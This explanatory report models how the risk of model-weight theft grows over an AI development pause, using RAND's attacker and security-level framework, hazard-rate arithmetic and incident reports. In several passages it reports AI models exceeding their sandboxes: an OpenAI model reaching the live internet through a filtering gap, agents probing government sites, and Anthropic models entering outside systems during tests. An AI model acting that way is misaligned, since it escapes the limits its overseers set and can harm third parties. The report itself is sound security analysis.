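# How the Risk of Model Weight Theft Grows with the Length of an AI Pause

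## Held model weights, the attackers who want them and how their defences are graded

An AI model's weights are the numbers that its training produced, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Most companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, keep the weights secret. Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to want them. A company that pauses development of more capable models out of caution still has to guard the weights it already has, and a longer pause gives thieves more time to steal them. How much risk each further month adds depends on who is trying to steal the weights and how good the defences are. Nobody has measured this added risk, and no theft rate for frontier weights is known.

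### What a copy is good for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights rather than another part of an AI system. The weights are the product of enormous computing power, a great deal of data and many refinements to the training method. The report cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that stealing the weights would save a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included.

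A thief who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the structure it had before training began. RAND estimated that the computing power to run the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes, about four for every three words). That price assumes access to suitable hardware, which a state or a company has but a lone hobbyist may not. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. With both, the thief can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further for other purposes.

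A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner's model runs as before and the owner may have no reason to look for a theft. The owner also cannot take the weights back, because recovering one copy does nothing about any others. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press coverage of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. This makes weights hard to guard over a long period, because a thief has to succeed only once and better security afterwards does not undo the theft. The defender's main natural advantage is the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes. Copying that much data out of the owner's systems (exfiltration) is easier to notice or block than copying out a short document.

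### Theft of weights and its neighbours

People also use the word "theft" for other losses that a pause affects differently, most importantly the loss of know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stolen weights give a thief immediate use of one model, whereas a thief who steals an insight gets no model but can apply the insight to every model they train from then on, if they have enough computing power, data and engineers. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication could have used it to improve each later model they trained.

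Insights also leak by other routes, because they are in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some are short enough to be overheard in a phone call. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but it cannot do the same with what its researchers know. A company could therefore protect its weights well for years and still lose its methods in the first month, although the two losses overlap somewhat because weights can reveal part of the method behind them.

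Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It takes a great many queries and produces an approximation of the original. RAND listed it among the ways to attack a model, alongside model extraction, in which the attacker tries to reconstruct the weights themselves from the model's answers. Both attacks require access to query the model, which attackers usually get because it is on the market, so withholding a model from sale does much more to prevent them than to stop someone from copying the weights file.

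Unauthorised use does not require copying the weights. An intruder with a stolen login, or an employee acting outside the rules, can run the model on the owner's own machines. This may do serious harm, but the owner can end it by cutting off access. After exfiltration, the owner has no control over the stolen copy.

### Pauses and holds

A pause is a period in which a developer, or several by agreement, stops training or releasing more capable models. A hold is a period in which a developer keeps a finished model's weights without releasing them. The two often coincide, but either can happen without the other, and the hold affects the risk of theft more directly.

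OpenAI had both in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September one of its models, which was meant to see only a stored copy of the web during a search task in training, found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later widened the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) counted this as the company's second halt in three months and reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training had resumed by 24 October, less than five weeks after the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which traced the model's internet access to a configuration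 error.

While training was paused, OpenAI also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 28 September 2026). The length of this hold did not depend on the pause, because a company can resume training and still withhold a finished model.

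Both decisions concerned model behaviour rather than theft. The fault is still relevant to theft because it was in a control on outbound traffic, and anyone exfiltrating weights over a network also needs an outbound connection.

Model weights are at risk of theft before and after a pause as well as during one, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights to itself. The risk ends only when the weights are published and anyone can download them. A hold makes the weights more valuable to a thief, because access to the model is not for sale. It may also make them easier to defend, if the developer keeps them on fewer machines than it would need to serve the public.

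OpenAI paused alone in September, leaving other companies free to carry on. A coordinated pause binds several developers, perhaps in several countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause together with rival laboratories at a staff meeting that month, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI also promised, in a policy text that month, to argue for compatible international approaches to when and how development should slow or stop. Governments were less keen. President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

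The risk of theft depends on whether one company pauses or everyone does, because this changes what a copy of the weights is worth and how many places hold one. If only one company pauses, its rivals may build an equally good model themselves and lose interest in its model. If everyone pauses, theft becomes one of the few ways to get ahead, and a thief can target the participant with the weakest defences.

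There is no agreed line between a brief pause and a long one. A pause of a few weeks is brief because the staff, buildings and likely attackers stay much the same. Over several years, employees may leave, equipment may age, and an intelligence service has time to plan an operation from scratch.

### Five classes of attack and five grades of defence

Comparing pauses of different lengths requires a way to describe attackers and defences. The usual one, which RAND introduced in 2024, sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). The table shows roughly the most effort an operation in each class involves, and each security level is meant to defend against the class with the same number.

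| Class of attack | Effort, at most roughly | Starting position | Typical operations | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks by more experienced ones | SL1 "can likely thwart" them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 "can likely thwart most" |
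| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; or an insider with few resources and significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 "can likely thwart" them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 "can likely thwart most" |
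| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The wording in the last column gets weaker towards the bottom. For SL5, RAND says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop most operations. The attacker classes are points on a continuum, and each can do everything the classes below it can. Their titles are illustrative, and where a title and a definition disagree, RAND uses the definition.

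RAND used expert judgement to set the levels in four steps. It interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats, and first defined the classes of attack with their help. Next it compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, most of which have been used in documented cases. The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5, and discussed the ratings in workshops. Finally, RAND assigned each measure against a given method to the lowest level whose matching class had scored above 1 for that method, adjusting for layered defences and for how measures interact.

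SL2 mostly requires applying good industry practice everywhere and keeping the weights on servers, never on laptops. It does not address insider threats. SL3 adds protection against insiders, restricts who can reach the weights and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and does not rely on ordinary software at critical points. SL5 requires eight layers and, except in production use, keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for SL5 facilities, but turning it into a working building would still take considerable work.

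The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged in 2026, which makes them a common vocabulary but adds no new evidence about weights. The scale is useful for identifying which attacker a defence is meant to stop, but much less useful for estimating probabilities.

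### Time in the definitions

RAND defines each class of operation partly by its length. An OC1 operation takes days, OC2 weeks, OC3 months and OC4 a year, while OC5 involves 1,000 people "spending years". The OC4 benchmark amounts to 100 person-years of labour, and an OC5 operation lasting two years (an illustrative figure) would amount to 2,000.

Attackers above OC2 could steal the weights even during a pause of a few weeks. The OC definitions measure an operation's effort, not how long it takes to succeed, so an operation with a year's budget may succeed in its first month. Attackers can also start before the pause. An intelligence service that began work on a company two years earlier could reach the weights on the pause's second day. But only a long pause gives an attacker time to begin from nothing, fail, and try again while the same weights are still worth having.

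Repetition matters most around SL4. This level addresses a class of operation that, by RAND's definition, each of the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 times a year. Those operations are spread across all of a state's targets, and the share aimed at any single AI company is unknown. But SL4 is meant to stop only "most" such attacks, and the experts' feasibility scores refer to a single operation. RAND warned that if many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single attempt.

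None of the five security levels specifies how long its protection must last. The definitions are the same whether a system can "likely" thwart an attacker for a month or for five years. Yet a developer choosing between a two-week pause and a two-year one needs to know how each added month affects the chance that somebody steals the weights.

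## From monthly risk to cumulative risk

Each month that a company holds a model's weights carries some chance of theft. The method for combining these monthly chances into a cumulative risk is the same whoever the thief is. Actuaries use it for deaths, and engineers use it for machine failures. It starts from the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance of theft in the next short interval, given that no theft has happened yet, divided by the length of that interval. At a hazard rate of 0.01 per month, weights that have not been stolen by today have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being stolen tomorrow.

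The survival function, S(t), is the probability that no theft has happened by time t. It equals 1 at the start of the hold. For the weights to be safe at the end of a short interval Δt, they must be safe at its start and then get through the interval itself:

S(t + Δt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δt)

As the interval shrinks towards zero, this becomes dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). Dividing both sides by S(t) gives d(ln S)/dt = −h(t), and integrating from the start of the hold to time t gives

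S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The cumulative probability of theft is 1 − S(t), where S(t) is the probability that the weights have not been stolen by time t. The cumulative probability depends only on the area under the hazard curve, so the formula works whether the hazard rate rises, falls or stays level during a pause. A month with a high rate adds the same area whether it comes early or late in the pause. A two-year pause carries the same total risk as a one-year pause at twice the rate.

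### A constant monthly risk

In the simplest case, the monthly probability of theft, p, never changes. The chance of getting through n months without a theft is then (1 − p)^n, so the cumulative probability of theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the general formula with a constant hazard rate of −ln(1 − p) per month, which is almost equal to p when p is small (0.01005 when p is 1%). The monthly risks in the table are illustrative.

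| Monthly risk | After 12 months | After 36 months | After 60 months | Theft as likely as not after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.8% | 16.5% | 26.0% | about 11½ years |
| 1% | 11.4% | 30.4% | 45.3% | about 5¾ years |
| 3% | 30.6% | 66.6% | 83.9% | just under 2 years |

At first, the cumulative risk grows almost in proportion to time. At 0.5% a month, the risk over 12 months is 5.8%, close to the 6% found by multiplying the monthly risk by the number of months. Multiplication gives the expected number of thefts, so it counts a year with two thefts twice, while the cumulative risk is the probability of at least one theft. The two figures nearly agree here because two thefts in a year are very unlikely at 0.5% a month. Over 60 months at 3% a month, multiplication gives 180%, which cannot be a probability. As a rule of thumb, multiplying is accurate enough while the result is below about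 10%.

The curve flattens because a month can only add to the total if the weights were still safe when it began. At 3% a month, the first month adds three percentage points. The sixtieth adds half a point, because by then there is only about a one in six chance that the weights are still safe. The monthly risk itself does not fall, so a company that knows its weights are still safe after five years faces the same 3% risk in the next month as it did in the first.

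A developer will not know its own monthly risk, p, and this uncertainty changes the estimated cumulative risk over a long pause. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%. The average of the two five-year risks is 55%, but using the average p of 1.75% gives 65%. Over one year, the two methods differ by less than a percentage point. A single best guess for p therefore works fairly well for a short pause but tends to overstate the risk of a long one.

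### Building the rate from attempts

A monthly rate is easier to argue about when it comes in parts. For any one attacker using any one route, the hazard rate is the number of attempts per month times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts arrive at random and succeed independently of each other, the rates for all attackers and routes simply add up. Every number in this example is invented:

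| Attacker and route | Attempts per month | Chance of success per attempt | Contribution to the monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, over the network | 20 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Intelligence services, by any route | 0.1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Employees copying the weights | 0.02 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Total | | | 1.0% |

Here the intelligence services make one attempt every ten months and still account for half the risk. A company that stopped every criminal attempt would lower its monthly rate only from 1.0% to 0.8%, even though its security staff would see far fewer attacks. RAND sorted its 38 methods of attack into nine categories and concluded that strong security against one category does not protect against the others. The sum also treats the rows as separate, but an attacker who finds one route closed may try another, so closing a route can reduce the risk by less than the figure in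 its row.

There is little evidence for the first column of such a table. RAND cited a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, or about 19 a month, but that count covers all their targets. RAND also noted that a state can reuse tools it has already built, so each additional operation costs much less than the first. No comparable count exists for operations against AI companies, and many attacks on those companies aren't aimed at weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a business's paid access to language models and leave it with the bill. Google's investigators had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Such attacks belong in the table only to the extent that the intruders might come across weights.

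RAND's feasibility scores can't be used directly in the second column because they are not percentages, although they do rate single operations regardless of how many there are. Each score is for the most capable attacker in its class against an average technology company with only basic security, roughly SL1. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when more steps are needed to steal them.

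A complete theft usually takes several such steps, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attacker has an even chance at each of four steps, the theft succeeds about 6% of the time. Each chance must be estimated assuming that the earlier steps worked, because an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, for instance, may find the next two steps easy.

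### When attempts succeed or fail together

Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one theft. Real attempts are often not independent, because many depend on the same weakness. In the extreme case, every attempt relies on a single flaw that has a 5% chance of existing, and all of them succeed if it exists and fail if it does not. Each attempt still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance of at least one theft is also 5%, however many people try.

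Most cases lie in between. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, and it lets in half of those who try it, each attempt again has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 10%. For a given chance per attempt, shared weaknesses therefore make at least one theft less likely than the independent formula implies, but they also make it more likely that several thieves succeed.

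Likewise, the constant-rate formula leaves out how the risk changes over time. If a developer leaves its systems unchanged, attackers who failed with one tool last month will probably fail with it again this month, so the cumulative risk levels off sooner than the table shows. New software, suppliers and staff bring new weaknesses, each of which gives attackers another independent chance. Attackers may also learn from their failures, which would make later attempts more likely to work.

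Defences protect less when their failures are correlated. Two layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through 1% if they fail independently. If one stolen login opens both, they can let through as much as 10%, in which case the second layer adds nothing. RAND therefore asks for independent layers of security rather than simply counting products.

### The public record of stolen weights

Because the parts of the rate are so uncertain, the obvious check is to count thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that no theft of closed weights, meaning weights the developer has not released, had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025.

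The closest later case is Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for other businesses. Greig reported that it discovered a breach on 6 October 2026, which investigators attributed to a well-known criminal group out for money. Later that month, intruders broke into an outside cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts. On the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, listed a few customers' unfinished model weights among the exposed data. He also noted that the company's first notice, on 9 October, had confirmed only that intruders had got at secrets such as access keys; the public learned about the models a month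 later.

This was a real loss of control over weights, but it does not count as the theft of a frontier model because the models were unfinished and belonged to a hosting company's customers. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described a break-in at OpenAI by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. That does not count either, because entering a company's systems is only part of what it takes to steal its weights.

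Distillation does not belong in the count either. US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of using it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the agencies are right, well-funded organisations already want what the weights contain. That is evidence about how many theft attempts to expect, but not about how often they succeed.

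That leaves the two leaks that RAND mentioned, and neither is a good guide to a hold. Meta had sent the weights of its LLaMA model to outside researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted a copy online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Both companies had already handed out copies, so nobody had to break into their systems or get terabytes past their monitoring. A developer that withholds a model has no such recipients. The two leaks also became known because the leakers published the models, whereas a competitor or an intelligence service has strong reason to keep a stolen model to itself.

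### What a record of zero can rule out

A record with no thefts still limits how high the theft rate can plausibly be. Statisticians estimate this limit with the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Suppose thefts happen at a constant rate of λ per laboratory-year, where a laboratory-year is one company holding frontier weights for one year. The chance of seeing no thefts in T laboratory-years is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. If the rate were above about 3/T, a record with no thefts would be less than 5% likely, so 3/T is an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence.

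Suppose five companies each held frontier weights for the five years up to the end of 2025. That makes 25 laboratory-years, so the upper limit is 3/25, or 12% a year. This is about 1% a month, the middle row of the first table. A record with no thefts is therefore compatible with a 30% chance of theft during a three-year hold.

The limit is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower, but it will take a long time to confirm that from the record. Another year without a theft at any of the five companies would lower the limit only from 12% to 10%. Showing that the monthly risk is below 0.1% would take 250 laboratory-years without a theft, or 50 years for the same five companies.

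The calculation also assumes that any theft would be public knowledge by now. If only a fraction d of thefts come to light, the expected number of known thefts is dλT and the limit rises to 3/(dT). No one has measured d for weights. As a rough guide, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests that were meant to have no internet access. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them. Three cases are far too few to set a rate, and terabytes leaving a network should be easier to spot than a login with a weak password. Still, if one theft in three came to light, the limit would triple to 3% a month, the bottom row of the table. If one in ten did, the limit would be 10% a month, or a 70% chance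 of theft within a year, and the clean record would rule out almost none of the rates that anyone seriously proposes.

The fraction surely differs between attackers. A gang that wants a ransom has to tell the victim what it took. But many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even ordinary data theft can go undetected for a while. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers took customers' prompts from three AI hosting firms for months before researchers caught them. The clean record is therefore decent evidence about criminals who make their thefts known, but very weak evidence about intelligence services, which made up half the risk in the invented example above.

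The 25 may also be too high. Companies that rely on the same cloud provider or software can be exposed to the same flaw, so five companies may provide less than five companies' worth of independent evidence. The early years should probably get less weight too, because a model from 2021 was less valuable to steal than one from 2026. Including the LLaMA and Mistral leaks would raise the number of events from zero to two, and the 3 in the formula would become 6.3.

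### Earlier uses of the same arithmetic

Engineers have long used this calculation for floods. A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The standard objection is that the calculation assumes a constant rate. Milly and colleagues argued in *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008) that climate change had undermined the assumption that past river records describe future floods. The problem is worse for model weights because thieves, unlike floods, adapt to defenses.

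Nuclear war is a closer parallel, since it too has no past cases from which to calculate a rate. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman estimated the risk from one path to war by splitting it into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a major crisis, or 6% a year, and estimated a one-in-three chance that such an event grows into something like the Cuban missile crisis. He put the chance that a crisis of that kind leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 1% to 22% over 50 years at a constant rate.

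The main objection is that this range is so wide. All of the width comes from the last two steps, for which there is no record. Their probabilities are judgements, and multiplying judgements together does not make them more reliable. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because governments change their behaviour after a crisis. Hellman's figure may be too low, however, because it covers only one path to war.

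His more general argument does not depend on the figures. Since the 1980s he has maintained that any constant risk, however small, eventually becomes a near certainty, and that lasting protection requires the risk to keep falling. In terms of the survival function, the area under the hazard curve must stay finite. If a developer's hazard rate were 12% in the first year and halved every year after that, the area would never exceed 0.24, and the chance of theft would stay below about 21% however long the hold lasted.

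Hellman's method would work reasonably well for weight theft. Break-ins at AI companies happen often enough to count, and an analyst could multiply their frequency by the chance that an intruder reaches the weights and the chance that the intruder then copies them out without being stopped. Nobody has published figures for those last two steps. Undetected thefts may also have occurred in some of the laboratory-years now counted as free of theft, a problem Hellman did not have because he could be certain that no nuclear war had taken place.

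## Whether the monthly risk rises or falls during a pause

Assuming a constant monthly risk keeps the arithmetic simple, but there are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Attacks take time to prepare, a developer may begin a pause with an intruder already in its network, and both attackers and defenders get better tools over time. Whether the monthly risk rises or falls matters most when comparing a short pause with a long one, because two attackers who each need 18 months on average can pose very different risks in the first three months.

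### Attacks that take several stages

A thief usually has to get into the developer's network, then reach the machines that hold the weights, and then copy the weights out. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of these stages takes six months on average, and that an attacker in the middle of a stage is equally likely to finish it in any given month. The whole theft then takes 18 months on average. The chance that it has happened by month t is

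1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/6

The three terms in the brackets, each multiplied by e^(−x), are the chances that the attacker has finished none, one or two of the stages. Statisticians call this an Erlang distribution. The table compares it with a constant rate that has the same 18-month average.

| Length of pause | Theft in three stages | Theft at a constant rate | Hazard rate of the staged attack at that point |
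|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4% | 15% | 1.3% a month |
| 12 months | 32% | 49% | 6.7% a month |
| 24 months | 76% | 74% | 10% a month |
| 36 months | 94% | 86% | 12% a month |

Over three months, a constant rate gives about ten times the risk of the staged attack. The cumulative risks are equal at about 22 months, and after that the staged attack is more likely to have succeeded. The staged attack's hazard rate starts at zero because nobody can finish three stages instantly. It then climbs towards 17% a month, since an attacker still trying after two or three years has probably reached the last stage. More stages strengthen this effect. An attack with six stages averaging three months each also takes 18 months on average, but the risk in the first three months is only 0.06%.

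These figures assume the attacker starts on the first day of the pause. An attacker who has already finished two of the three stages has a 39% chance of stealing the weights within three months. A company with valuable weights has probably already attracted several attackers, some of whom have just started and some of whom are nearly done. The combined rate for a large group of attackers at different stages is roughly constant. The staged model therefore fits best when the pause itself attracts the attacker, such as an intelligence service that decides to steal a model because it cannot buy access.

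Defenders can also interrupt an attack. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* treats an intrusion as a series of phases and allows for detection in any of them. Suppose the defender takes six months on average to find the attacker in each of the three stages above, and the attacker then has to start over. At every stage the attacker is as likely to lose access as to advance, and the average time to a theft rises from 18 months to 42. Defenders often take longer than six months, and some intruders stay undetected for years.

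### Experiments on how long a break-in takes

Most of the evidence on how the risk changes over the course of an attack is old and comes from small studies. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) described what they believed was the first experiment of its kind. They invited final-year computer engineering students to attack a working network of 22 Unix workstations and one file server. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not to the file server. The researchers planted no flaws, and the regular administrator monitored the system lightly, as usual.

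The researchers wanted to measure risk against effort instead of calendar time, because a year without attacks doesn't show that a system can resist them. They proposed a combined measure of the attacker's time, skill, money and other resources, and defined security as the chance of surviving a given amount of effort. During a pause, the hazard rate is then the risk per unit of effort multiplied by the effort attackers put in each month. One of the questions the pilot was meant to explore was how to find a usable unit, since an hour of an expert's time is worth more than an hour of a beginner's.

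Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from such experiments to propose, in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any early breach to luck. In the standard attack phase, breaches become much more likely, and the times between them fit an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard rate would produce. In the innovative phase, attackers have to devise new methods, and their chance of success drops again.

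This gives some support to both models, because the risk is low at first, as in a staged attack, and then roughly constant for a while. It also suggests that one attacker's chances against an unchanged system eventually fall. But the three phases are a hypothesis based on students who already had accounts, so they didn't have to break in from outside. They also didn't have to get terabytes of data past monitoring. A state, unlike a student, can replace a team that has run out of ideas.

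*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, 2005) estimates how long an attacker needs to take over one machine that is visible from outside. An attacker with a suitable exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, needs one working day. An attacker who knows of a flaw but has no exploit for it needs 5.8 days for each flaw tried. If no known flaw is usable, the attacker has to wait for a new one, and the model assumes that one appears about every 30 days.

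The chance that an attacker has a suitable exploit ready is 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of known flaws on the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the number of known flaws in all software. The researchers set k at 9,447, the count in a public database, and assumed that an expert has 450 exploits. On a machine with 19 known flaws, the expert has a suitable exploit about 60% of the time. Taking over the machine takes an average of 1 day with a suitable exploit and 5.8 days without one, so the overall average is 0.6 × 1 day plus 0.4 × 5.8 days, or about 2.9 days.

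That machine was the weakest point in an industrial control system that the group studied before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade removed 86% of the serious flaws that a scanning tool had found across the system, but the machine still had 11 of its 19. An expert's average time rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 days, and a novice's from 55.5 to 79.1. With no known flaws, the model gives 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice.

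McQueen and colleagues warned that nobody had validated these estimates. They chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily", and they assumed that exploits are spread evenly over all flaws, which they said was incorrect. The network had no firewall, and the day counts are for a single machine, while a thief after model weights would have to get through several machines. The same group's *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small Scada Control System* links machines into a chart of attack stages with an expected time for each step. Researchers still use the measure, and Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2022) updated it for industrial systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*.

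The direction of the results is more useful for understanding a pause than the exact numbers of days. Removing most of the flaws helps little if the attacker's best route stays open. People also keep discovering flaws in existing software, so breaking in takes less and less time unless defenders keep installing fixes. A developer that leaves its systems untouched during a pause therefore faces a rising monthly risk of theft, even if its attackers get no better.

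### How long a secret flaw stays useful

A developer that installs every fix is still exposed to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have no fix. An attacker can keep one in reserve until a good target appears. If these flaws quickly became publicly known, an attacker's reserve would shrink during a pause.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that undisclosed software flaws usually stay secret for years. The two RAND researchers had rare access to records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. For 127 of these, they could tell how long the underlying flaw had stayed secret, or that it was still secret when the study ended. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

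The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. A constant hazard rate fitted the data reasonably well. The researchers looked for features that distinguished the long-lived flaws, such as the type of flaw or the affected operating system, but found none that was statistically significant.

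At that constant rate, an attacker who has a secret flaw on the first day of a pause has a 96% chance of still having it after three months, and a 65% chance after three years. With five such flaws that come to light independently, the chance that at least one lasts three years is over 99%. Waiting therefore does little to weaken a well-prepared attacker. It also gives other attackers time to build exploits, because the group needed a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less, so even a two-week pause is long enough for some attackers.

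These lifetimes come from one group's collection, which may not be typical. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as discovered only when somebody made it public, so several attackers may have known about it before then. About 20 to 30 of the later exploits are missing because they were too sensitive to share. The data also end in 2016, long before AI models could search for flaws. Even a flaw that stays secret for years is useful against a developer only if that developer runs the affected software.

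### Risk that is already there on the first day

Some of the risk predates the pause, because somebody may already have stolen the weights. If the chance of that is q, and the monthly risk afterwards is p, the chance that a thief has a copy after n months is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. If q is 10% and p is 1%, again as an illustration, the total after three months is 13%, compared with 3% without the earlier theft risk. After three years it is 37%, compared with 30%. In this example, most of the risk in a brief pause comes from before the pause, and ending the pause sooner would not reduce that part.

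Intruders who are in the network but have not yet reached the weights are most dangerous in the first months of a pause, because they have already finished part of the attack. The developer can still find and remove them, so a search of the network before or just after the pause begins is worth more than the same search a year later.

New security measures also take time to set up. If the monthly risk is 4% for the first three months, while the developer is still moving the weights to better-guarded machines, and 0.5% after that, the total risk is 12% after three months and 25% after three years. Nearly half of the three-year risk comes in the first three months. A developer can finish this work beforehand if it plans the pause, but not if it stops suddenly after an accident.

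In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it thought would be too useful to hackers for a general release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, the company limited it to about 40 large firms so that they could fix flaws in their systems before attackers found them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that a handful of outsiders in a private online chat reached the model on the day of the announcement. One of them had access through a job with an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

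The group was still using the model when Bloomberg's story appeared later that month, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 firms probably had access. He also inferred that China must have got in, but gave no direct evidence.

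This was unauthorised use of a model on someone else's machines, not theft of its weights, so it is only weak evidence of how hard the weights would have been to copy. But it does show how fast outsiders can act when they have prepared. The contractor's login and the leaked details both existed before the announcement, and only the model was missing. The route through a vendor existed because the company let outsiders work with its models, and a developer that keeps a model entirely to itself can close it.

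### When nobody knows the rate

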